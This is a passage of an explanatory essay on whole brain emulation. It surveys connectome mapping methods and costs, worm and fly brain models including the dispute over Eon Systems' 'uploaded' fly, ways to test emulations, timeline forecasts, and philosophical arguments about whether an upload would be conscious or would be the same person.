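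The barcodes let software follow a neuron about eight times as far before making an error as it could with a single colour. They also let it rejoin neurons across small gaps, and in simulations across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. Without this, a torn or missing slice would interrupt the tracing of every neuron that runs through it.

Only 146 of the 298 cell bodies in the sample had a barcode, and about a fifth of those shared theirs with another cell. Park and colleagues estimate that in a sample of about 5,000 labelled cells, only half would have a unique barcode, and a mouse brain has 70 million neurons. But two neurons with the same barcode cause confusion only where their branches come close. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, about 10 million neurons in a human brain, or roughly one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

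Getting the barcodes into the cells may be harder than telling them apart. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells. Neurons can make the proteins only while alive, so anyone who wanted a barcoded scan would have to let a virus infect their whole brain before they died.

Some researchers read barcodes without a microscope. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes one such method, Connectome-seq, in which each neuron carries its own RNA barcode to its synapses. The researchers isolate the synapses and sequence the RNA to find which two barcodes occur together in each. They have mapped the connections of more than 1,000 mouse neurons this way. Sequencing could make connectomes much cheaper, but it doesn't record the size of each synapse, which is a good guide to its strength.

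### What researchers have mapped

Complete maps exist only for very small animals. The table uses counts and volumes from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest scan that shows synapses | Share of brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | whole nervous system, about ten times | all |
| Fruit fly, adult | 140,000 | whole brain; in a male, the nerve cord as well | all |
| Zebrafish, larva | 100,000 | whole brain, with proofreading under way | all |
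| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.05 mm³ of temporal cortex | 0.00009% |

The share of the human brain in the sample is the sample's volume divided by that of a whole brain, taken here as 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues give this share as 0.00007 percent in one place, which is about right for a large brain, and as 0.000001 percent in another, which is far too low.

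Most of the tracing in the two mammalian samples is still uncorrected. The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and by January 2025 proofreaders had corrected about 1,700 axons. The human sample, which surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy, contains about 16,000 neurons. People had fully checked 104 of them by its first release, and a whole human brain has about 86 billion.

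Two American projects aim to scan 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, a little over 2 percent of the whole. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reported in October 2026 that Davi Bock would instead spend the $19 million on many smaller scans for researchers who lack the necessary microscopes. Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the map of the female fly's brain. Comparing the scanned samples could show how much wiring varies between individuals, but the project won't scan a whole mammalian brain.

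### The price of a mouse brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map an entire mouse brain. According to Schons's summary in Asimov Press, imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron, and the whole project could take 17 years. E11 Bio's adapted breakdown (2024) also includes $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the neurons automatically.

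Schons now thinks that $100 million and about five years could be enough, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. Most of the saving has to come from proofreading. Schons puts PATHFINDER's speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours. At $10 an hour, that would cost $74 million, about a hundredth of the Wellcome Trust's lower figure. Only $26 million would be left for everything else, so barcodes would have to reduce the labour further or imaging would have to become very cheap.

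Getting the three advances to work together may be a bigger obstacle than imaging. At the speed Tavakoli and colleagues reached with a standard microscope, imaging a mouse brain would take about 370 microscope-years, so 75 such microscopes could finish in five years. But PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain comes from electron microscope images, not expanded tissue. Park and colleagues tested their barcodes on a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, with voxels too coarse to trace every thin axon. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues describe the barcodes as unproven at scale and expect a full mouse programme to cost between $100 million and about $1 billion. The cost would be near $100 million only if nearly everything went well.

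### From mouse to human

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues project that twenty of the 91-beam electron microscopes would take four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years in all:

5 × 10<sup>17</sup> voxels ÷ (2 × 10<sup>8</sup> voxels per second) = 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds ≈ 80 years

Multiplying by 2,400 gives 192,000 microscope-years for a human. Finishing in ten years would take 19,200 microscopes, which would cost almost $100 billion at $5 million each. The true number could be higher, because elsewhere in the same report Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a five-year mouse scan would need 40 to 50 microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years.

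Faster optics could sharply reduce these numbers. A light microscope called ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels a second and costs no more than about $250,000, but its images are much too coarse to show synapses. If it could keep that speed with voxels as small as LICONN's, imaging a human brain would take about 16,500 microscope-years. Some 1,650 microscopes, costing about $400 million, could then finish in ten years. Reading 23 labels at the coarser resolution that Park and colleagues used would add about 9,400 microscope-years. Nobody has yet combined this speed with this resolution, and the calculation leaves out the work of expanding, staining and washing thousands of litres of gel.

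X-ray imaging is already fast enough that the SYNAPSE collaboration, a group of laboratories in the Asia-Pacific region, can image a cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, one beamline would scan a human brain in a little over two years. The group's target resolution is 300 nanometres, which is enough to show cells and long fibres but not synapses. In theory, expanding the tissue first might make synapses visible. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) compares the available techniques and concludes that mouse connectomes could soon be feasible, while human ones are a more distant goal.

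The images would also take up a lot of storage. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain fills half an exabyte (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) if each voxel takes one byte, and one exabyte if it takes two. A human brain would fill between 1,000 and 2,800 exabytes, while the world's digital storage in 2025 came to about 16,000. But software can already compress electron microscope images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce a human scan to 22 exabytes at most. The largest data centres hold several exabytes each, so storage would be expensive but not prohibitive.

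Proofreading is harder to scale up. At the rate Schons gives for PATHFINDER, checking a human brain would take 18 billion hours, or a year's work for about 9 million people, and cost about $180 billion. No project could realistically recruit and train that many proofreaders, so a human connectome will probably require software that needs almost no human correction.

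## What running brain models have achieved

The models closest to emulation are of worms and flies, whose wiring biologists have mapped. Models of mammalian brains can be far larger, but their builders have had to guess most of the wiring. No model yet learns, remembers and behaves as the original animal did.

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. BAAIWorm, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, combines a model of the worm's nervous system with a soft virtual body in a simulated environment. Each model neuron has a realistic shape and is divided into several compartments, and the researchers tuned the network until its activity resembled recordings from living worms. The neurons drive the muscles, and the resulting movement changes what the neurons sense. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does.

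A 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, ranks BAAIWorm as the most advanced simulation of a whole organism. According to the essay, the model's main shortfalls are that its synapses are fixed, so the simulated worm can't learn, and that it doesn't represent any individual animal. Real worms have only 302 neurons but can learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that made them ill.

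Schons writes in Asimov Press that critics of the field point to the lack of a convincing digital worm, forty years after the first wiring diagram. But that diagram combined data from several animals, and the recordings needed to estimate the strength of its connections are hard to make. A worm's head is only 50 micrometres wide, and as the animal crawls it swings almost twice that distance every second. The body also bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Schons says the best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm that is held still, and less than a third in one that moves freely.

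Researchers also can't measure a few of the worm's neurons of each type and apply the results to the rest, because its 302 neurons belong to more than 100 types. They would have to measure most of them separately. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to do this with optogenetics, a technique that alters neurons genetically so that light can switch them on or off. Researchers would stimulate the neurons in turn and record how the others respond. If modellers had all these measurements and still couldn't simulate the worm realistically, the case for emulating larger brains would be much weaker.

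### A fly brain made of identical neurons

Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the brain of an adult fruit fly, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and gave every neuron the same threshold, resting voltage and time constant. The strength *w* of each connection came from a simple formula:

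*w* = *k* × *s* × *n*

Here *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons, and *s* is +1 if the synapses excite the receiving neuron and −1 if they inhibit it. The constant *k* is the same for the whole brain. Shiu's team set it by trial and error (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

The team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and followed the activity through the brain. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The researchers also activated neurons in the model's feeding region to predict which would make a motor neuron fire, then confirmed the predictions in living flies with optogenetics. When they stimulated touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, the model activated the small circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

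The connectome must therefore contain a lot of information about function, since the model used almost no other information. But flies are a favourable case. Mineault notes that their brains are wired very similarly from one animal to the next, and that much of their behaviour depends on this wiring. Learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Schons adds that most of the virtual brain was silenced to keep it from interfering with the feeding response. The model did not reproduce flight, courtship, song or learning.

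Other modellers keep the measured wiring but use training to find parameter values missing from the connectome. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did this for 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system, training the network on a visual task. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that a simulated optic lobe, the part of the fly's brain that handles vision, accurately predicts which neurons respond to which images. Training can make a model more accurate, but it can also find values that suit the task but differ from those in a living fly.

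### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Flickering dots beside it represent its brain. Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with 91 percent "behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Andregg acknowledged that nobody had scanned the fly's body and that the model could not form long-term memories. Another founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, called the fly the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

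Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the system worked. Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body, NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Shiu now works at Eon and is also one of the five authors of the 2025 report on brain emulation. The system repeats the following loop:

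1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg triggers taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust triggers touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates the response over 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and converts it into commands. Neurons called DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
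4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The brain model sends a command something like "turn left", and controllers that researchers had already trained to imitate a walking fly turn it into leg movements. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, do this, but Eon's model contains none of them. Only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain are used to control the body, and Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each would affect it. They also included Lappalainen's visual model, but admit that its activity is "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

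The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, published a detailed rebuttal titled *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argues that a body with so much built-in skill hides the brain model's mistakes. If the controllers turn almost any signal into a steady walk, random noise or the output of another animal's brain could look like fly behaviour. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action ever makes sense. A script with three rules (groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced a similar video.

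Other virtual flies support this criticism. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies realistically under the control of a neural network trained on the movements of real flies. Another group connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body, which also walked realistically after training.

Critics also wanted evidence about what happened inside the brain model. A living fly has a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. Carboncopies asks whether Eon's model has this compass, whether its responses change with its internal state, and whether it carries one particular fly's memories. Eon concedes that the model largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning.

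Eon also published little evidence. Neither Andregg's announcement nor Eon's technical post explains how the 91 percent figure was measured. Futurism mentions a similar figure, 95 percent, but attributes it to the 2024 research, in which the brain model had no body. The neuroscientists Shahab Bakhtiari and Alexander Bates told The Verge that Eon's write-up lacked the detail needed to support the claim, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had not released the code for the embodied part.

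Eon's defenders answer that the technical post was open about all these limitations, and that uploading comes in degrees. They find it remarkable that the brain model works at all, since a simulation of 140,000 identical neurons might have produced only noise. Instead, sugar leads to feeding and dust leads to grooming, which they see as weak evidence that an emulator can infer much of the necessary detail from the wiring. Some also think it makes sense to connect rough models early, because a working system shows which parts fail.

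The point about wiring is sound, but the evidence for it comes from the 2024 model, which already linked sugar to feeding without a body. Attaching the body was useful engineering that added little to our knowledge of the brain. If any model with some real wiring counts as a partial upload, the 2024 model was one too, and the term no longer distinguishes uploads from ordinary neuroscience. Eon's fly also combines the brain wiring of one fly with the body of another and a generic visual system, so it is not a copy of one individual. Nobody has shown that it retains anything the scanned fly had learned.

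### Adding the nerve cord

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia Research Campus. Modellers can now trace a command within a single animal, from its brain to the neurons that move its legs.

Hobbyists soon connected the map of the fruit fly's brain to video games, a robot and a trading account. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) contrasted the ten years Google spent mapping the brain with the two days a master's student needed to get it flying in Minecraft using GPT-6. Mineault looked into the demonstrations and found that most of those with available source code didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one track, made little use of what it saw and failed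 on other tracks. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, so the added network could perform the task without using the connectome.

The model by Minnick and colleagues, which guided a simulated fly to most odour sources, is more informative because nobody trained it to make up for faults in the wiring. In research on walking, one group simulated 4,604 neurons involved in controlling the front legs and found that the smallest circuit able to produce a stepping rhythm had three neurons. The group also used optogenetics in living flies to test the model's predictions about which brain signals start the rhythm. The wiring of the nerve cord may therefore be able to generate some of the movement that Eon's controllers supplied ready-made.

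### Mice and humans

The Allen Institute in Seattle describes a model of a column of mouse visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. Schons gives the number as 50,000, which is roughly how many neurons in the column's core have detailed shapes and channels. Simpler point neurons surround them. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that detailed cortical models of this kind use algorithms to infer the connections from limited data. Such a model can help researchers study how a typical piece of cortex works, but it doesn't reproduce the cortex of any particular mouse.

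In the largest simulation so far, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai modeled 86 billion neurons in 2024 on about 14,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI. According to Asimov Press, the model ran at 1/120 of real time and covered about five minutes of brain activity, which would have taken about ten hours. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number.

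The run showed that a supercomputer can update 86 billion simple neurons and pass signals between them, but not that they did what the author's own neurons would have done, because the researchers didn't know how the author's neurons were connected or how each one behaved. A network with the same number of neurons and random connections would have tested the hardware almost as well. The fly model has about 600,000 times fewer neurons but is much closer to an emulation, because its connections come from a real brain and biologists can check its predictions one neuron at a time.

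Researchers have argued about the size of brain simulations. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, but the ten years passed without a working model. When IBM's Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation of a cat brain later in 2009, Markram sent IBM an angry letter, as Sebastian Seung recounts in Scientific American. Markram's Blue Brain Project modelled neurons in far more detail than IBM's simulation, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later took up related goals.

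### How to test an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard way to judge whether an emulation is faithful. A good standard would need several tests, because a model can pass a single test for the wrong reasons.

A model should predict recordings that its builders did not use to fit it. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish during behavioural tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain. Their benchmark, ZAPBench, tests how well models predict the fish's neural activity. But a program can predict activity from statistical patterns without reproducing its causes, so it matters whether adding the wiring diagram improves the predictions. Researchers also cannot expect a model to match the activity exactly for long. It is fairer to test whether the model differs from the animal more than the animal differs from itself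 on repeated trials.

A model can predict recordings of neural activity and still be wrong about which neurons drive which. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together because a third neuron, C, drives both. A model in which A drives B could predict the recordings as well as the correct model. Silencing A would reveal the error, because B would keep firing in the animal but stop in the model. Shiu's team used optogenetics to run this kind of test, but only on parts of the feeding circuit.

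Experiments that connect a brain model to a fly's body need controls. Researchers can replace the brain model with random signals, or scramble its wiring, and run the same body in the same world. If the fly still behaves normally, its behaviour is not evidence for the brain model. Researchers can also test the fly in situations the modellers didn't plan for, where a script or a narrowly trained network is likely to fail.

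**Learning.** An emulation should learn and forget habits about as fast as the animal it copies, and respond differently when it is hungry, tired or frightened. None of the models described above has passed a test like this, and models with frozen synapses can't pass one.

Researchers could test whether emulations preserve individual memories by using flies, which can learn to avoid an odour that comes with an electric shock. They could train ten flies, tossing a coin for each to decide which of two odours it should learn to avoid. A second team, without knowing the results of the tosses, would scan the flies and build an emulation of each. If every emulation avoided the right odour, luck would be a poor explanation, since the chance of ten correct guesses is 1 in 1,024. The test would be hard to pass. Shiu's method, which counts synapses, would miss any memory that changed their strength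 but not their number.

Carboncopies would also examine the emulation when it has no task. This matters more for uploads than for research models, because people spend much of their lives thinking without moving. Human uploads would be especially hard to test, since nobody can record most of a person's neurons before death. Friends could ask an upload about shared experiences that nobody had written down, but most evidence that its brain activity was accurate would have to come from earlier work on animals.

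### Forecasts

In his Asimov Press essay, Schons gives an optimistic schedule. An accurate emulation of a fly, or of another animal with fewer than a million neurons, could arrive in three to eight years. A mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He bases these dates on conversations with experts and technology trends, and he says they could easily be wrong. A mouse might take ten years longer and a human 20 to 50 years longer, and the costs could be ten times higher.

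The schedule also depends on funding and on success with small animals. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Copying one person's memories and personality would be a further step, and he gives no date for it.

In May 2026, the Allen Institute also gave three to eight years for flies and zebrafish, and a few decades for humans. It was describing the 2025 report, which one of its own researchers, Anton Arkhipov, co-authored, so these figures aren't independent support for Schons's forecast.

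The Decoder reports that Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, so Eon would have to either produce a connectome much faster than anyone else expects or guess most of the wiring, as earlier modellers of mammal brains did. Guessing could produce a model with 70 million neurons by 2028, but it would not be an emulation of a mouse.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 experts on when computers might first have conscious experience. The experts rated brain simulations as the most likely kind of system to be capable of consciousness in principle, with a median probability of 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for machine learning. But they gave brain simulation only a 15 percent chance of producing the first conscious computer, and machine learning 50 percent. Some participants cited the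 disappointing record of large brain projects and the far greater investment in machine learning.

In the same survey, 89 percent thought conscious computers of any kind were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental task people can. Caviola and Saad caution that this may partly reflect respondents' confidence that AGI is close. The 15 percent isn't a forecast of whether anyone will build a brain emulation, since an emulation could arrive second or work without being conscious.

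### Which steps AI could shorten

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also expects AGI to come first, probably within five to ten years. It then estimates how long a human emulation would take if AI far better than human researchers took over the work:

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Working out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scanning and emulating at least one mouse, then checking its behaviour | 2–4 months |
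| Preparing and scanning a human brain | 2–4 months |

Most of the steps have to happen in sequence, and together they take 7 to 20 months. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the total at about six months if nearly everything goes right and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, but says it could easily take more than a year.

This is compatible with Schons's date in the late 2040s, because his schedule doesn't assume that such an AI will exist. If AGI arrived in 2030 and people made emulation a priority, a human emulation would be possible in the early 2030s by the essay's reasoning. If governments halted AI development, or nobody wanted to pay for the scan, it could come much later.

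AI can help most with work done on computers, such as tracing neurons, correcting errors, fitting models, writing software and choosing the next experiment. It already does much of the tracing. International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that reconstructing the male fly's brain relied almost entirely on AI, including a program that filled in gaps between blocks of tissue. The student's two-day Minecraft project shows how quickly people can now build software around a finished map. But dissecting the fly, slicing its brain and putting the slices under a microscope were still physical work.

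Experiments on how synapses change would be slow even with excellent AI, because each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature. Researchers could grow the neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and destroy them at set times to measure what had changed. The essay estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million measurements $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many an emulation would need. Molecular simulations could replace some of the experiments, but with current methods each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Better algorithms could reduce that cost, although researchers would still want at least one batch of living neurons to check the results.

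Preparing human tissue takes at least several weeks. Extra microscopes can shorten the imaging but not the preparation, and they have to be built first. Animals also need time to learn and forget, so testing whether an emulated mouse remembers something for three months takes three months with the living mouse, even if the emulation can run faster.

Schons doubts that faster AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up individual steps, because there are dozens of interdependent steps. Scientists might also discover that they need hundreds of molecular labels per neuron, which could make brains already scanned without those labels useless for emulation. The essay's timetable allows for one or two rounds of testing on mice. If the worm and the fly are any guide, the first emulated mouse will reveal more missing biology than those rounds could resolve.

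## Whether an upload would be conscious, and whether it would be you

Comparing an emulation's activity, learning or behaviour with the original's can't show whether the emulation is conscious or whether the original person has survived. These are separate questions. If a woman dies and her identical twin lives, the twin is conscious, but the woman hasn't survived.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

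*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) gives the best-known argument that an upload would be conscious. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers defends the principle that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain has the same experiences, whatever it is made of. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on the system's inputs. These must be described in enough detail to determine how the system would behave in any situation.

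The argument supposes that the principle is false and looks for an absurd result:

1. Suppose a silicon copy of a person's brain, with the same functional organisation, would be unconscious because it is made of silicon.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the brain into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. The person would behave normally throughout.
3. Consciousness would have to vanish somewhere along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
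4. It would not vanish suddenly. If it did, swapping one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and the known laws of nature contain no such jumps.
5. It would not fade gradually, because a rational person would then be badly wrong about their own experience.
6. So it doesn't vanish, and the silicon copy is conscious.

Most of the dispute is about the fifth step. Chalmers describes a patient called Joe who is halfway through the replacement and watching a basketball game. If Joe's experience has half faded, the bright red uniforms look pale pink to him and the roar of the crowd sounds like a distant rumble. But his brain still does everything it did before, so he says, and believes, that the uniforms are bright and the crowd is too loud. Chalmers thinks a healthy, attentive person could not be so wrong about his own experience. Some people with brain damage insist they can see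 when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

In 1992 the philosopher John Searle imagined a version of the operation in which the patient does notice. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly saying that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could produce this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips are having the thought.

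A second argument, about "dancing" qualia, addresses the possibility that the copy has experiences but sees blue where the original saw red. If the two ends of the series differ as much as red and blue, then somewhere along it two brains that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts must have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth beside the living tissue, with a switch between them. Each flip would make an apple look blue instead of red, or red instead of blue, and the person would notice nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading. He adds that our brains constantly change at the molecular level, so if such details mattered, our experience of colour might already be changing without our noticing.

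The switch can't directly test an upload that runs much faster or slower than a brain, because their circuits would not work together. But one could slow down the faster system and then run the test. The only possibility left would be the odd one that speed alone changes how red looks.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two, and then offers a way to resist it. Suppose someone replaces a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. The statue never becomes a bronze of anyone else. For a while it is unclear whether it is still a bronze, and eventually it isn't. If consciousness is specifically a pattern of brain activity, Joe's case could be similar. He would never see pale pink. Instead, it would become unclear whether he had his original vivid experience or none at all, so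 he would never definitely be both conscious and wrong about what he sees.

This reply needs two controversial assumptions: that consciousness has borderline cases, which Chalmers doubts, and that an experience depends on the brain's activity as a whole. Without the second, surgeons could replace all the visual neurons first and leave a man who heard normally but was blind without knowing it. Mogensen also reports Ned Block's objection that if Joe's introspection is failing this badly, something is wrong with him, and that calling him healthy because he functions normally assumes what Chalmers set out to prove.

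Chalmers claimed only that denying the principle has implausible consequences, not that he had proved it. Mogensen and Block make those consequences look less implausible. The argument also covers only exact functional copies. An upload whose synapses couldn't change, or that left out brain chemistry, would sometimes behave differently from the original, so the argument couldn't show that it was conscious, though it might be.

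### Why a program might feel nothing

Searle argued in 1980 that simulating a brain would not by itself produce consciousness, just as simulating a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. He thought that brains cause consciousness through their particular physical powers, and that a program describing those powers does not thereby have them. He therefore rejected the principle and accepted that experience could fade while behaviour stayed the same.

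Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, agrees that a simulated storm gets nothing wet, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties, such as wetness, depend on what a thing is made of, while others depend only on how its parts affect one another. The storm example shows that properties of the first kind exist, but not that consciousness is one of them, so it doesn't support Searle's view.

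Under integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect brain emulation. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts constrain one another's past and future states as a single whole. In an ordinary computer, those parts are the transistors, not the neurons they represent, and each transistor interacts directly with only a few others. Chips physically wired like neurons might have a great deal of consciousness.

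A supporter of the theory could therefore accept the neuron-by-neuron operation, given the right chips, but not the transfer to an ordinary computer. Chalmers tries to cover that transfer too, by imagining tiny people who do the work of the neurons, then combine their jobs and keep written records until one clerk does everything. He thinks the experience would survive, though the clerk wouldn't be the one having it. On Tononi's theory, the experience would dwindle as the jobs were combined, even though the behaviour stayed the same, so the theory's supporters have to reject the fifth step. If they are right, whether an upload is conscious could depend on the hardware it runs on.

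The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on being alive. He sees the brain as a prediction machine whose most basic job is to keep the body's inner state within safe limits. SelfAwarePatterns' *Why embodiment does not make mind copying impossible* (2017) relays a report of a talk in which Seth said uploading is impossible because mind and body are so tightly bound together. That account is third-hand, but the view it describes challenges the second step of Chalmers's argument. A neuron has to feed itself, repair itself and clear its waste, and these processes affect how it fires, so a chip that did everything a neuron does might have to be alive.

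Chalmers's answer to such objections is that if no chip can do a neuron's job, then no silicon copy has the right organisation, and the principle still holds for any copy that does. This saves the principle but doesn't help anyone hoping to be uploaded. A better answer for them is that an emulation could include the neuron's metabolism, if it matters. Seth would then have to explain why simulated metabolism isn't enough, which is the same issue Searle raised with his simulated storm.

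Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* (2026), the published version of a talk given that year at a symposium in Vienna, accuses uploaders of a more basic error. It calls this the abstraction fallacy, or mistaking the map for the territory. The essay argues that scientists describe the brain as separate parts following rules because the description is useful, and that uploaders then treat the description as the mind itself and suppose they can move it elsewhere. It compares Chalmers's operation with the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one. A new plank can do exactly what the old one did, the essay says, because a ship's planks are finite in number, well defined and easy to separate, whereas living tissue is a continuous tangle of chemical, electrical and mechanical processes.

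This is a good warning against assuming that neurons are like planks. But a running emulation is a physical machine whose states cause one another, not just a description. The dispute is over whether they do so in the way that matters, and calling the emulation a map assumes that they don't.

Experiments may never settle whether an upload would be conscious. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, calls this an empirical question, which we can answer only by building an accurate emulation and seeing what happens. Until then, he thinks we have no reason to expect a mind in anything but a living body, or to expect that its experiences would match the original's. But an accurate emulation will say it is conscious whether or not it is, because the original would. Chalmers predicts that people will stop doubting once their friends and relatives have partly artificial brains and seem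 unchanged. He may be right, but their conviction would not be evidence that uploads are conscious.

### Three ways to upload Dave

The rest of this section assumes that uploads are conscious. Whether a man called Dave survives uploading may depend on the method. A machine might destroy his brain while scanning it, scan it harmlessly and leave him alive alongside his upload, or replace his neurons one by one.

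Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Psychological views require the right kind of continuity in memory and character, while biological views require the continued life of an organism or a brain. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that strict identity isn't what we should care about, because a person could have what matters in survival even if nobody in the future was, strictly speaking, that person.

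| View | Scan destroys the brain | Scan leaves Dave alive | Chips replace neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Dave survives | Disputed, since there are two candidates | Dave survives |
| Biological | Dave dies | Dave stays in his body; the upload is somebody new | Doubtful, since no living brain remains |
| Survival is not identity | What matters continues | What matters continues twice | What matters continues |

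In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 percent leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent towards a biological one. Asked about a teleporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38 percent said the traveller survives and 31 percent said the traveller dies. Asked about uploading itself, about twice as many respondents to a 2020 survey answered death as survival.

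The hardest case for people who think they would survive uploading is a scan that leaves the brain unharmed. After such a scan, Dave gets up and goes home. Almost everyone would say that he is Dave and that the upload is a copy. But if the upload isn't Dave while he is alive, it's hard to see how destroying his brain could turn it into him. One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. That is the man in the scanner if he lives, and the upload if he doesn't. On this view, whether the upload is Dave depends on what happened to someone else, the man in the scanner.

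The philosopher Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that a technician could run two uploads from one scan of Dave. They can't both be Dave, because they are two people and he was one. Some psychological theorists say that Dave survives only if there is no branching. Taken strictly, that rule would make even a physically harmless scan fatal, since it would leave two people psychologically continuous with Dave. If someone secretly copied your brain, you would cease to exist without anybody noticing.

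Olson also imagines two societies with a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to question about his philosophy and would rather spare the man himself the questioning. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein back to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan, so there seems to be no difference between uploading a person to bring him back and uploading him to make someone new.

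Olson thinks these puzzles come from a simpler problem. He argues that we are material things, and that you can't move a material thing, such as a shoe, by sending information about it. He adds that each of us was once an embryo, which no computer ever was. This is a strong objection if we are organisms or brains, but supporters of psychological views deny that we are either.

### Does doing it slowly help?

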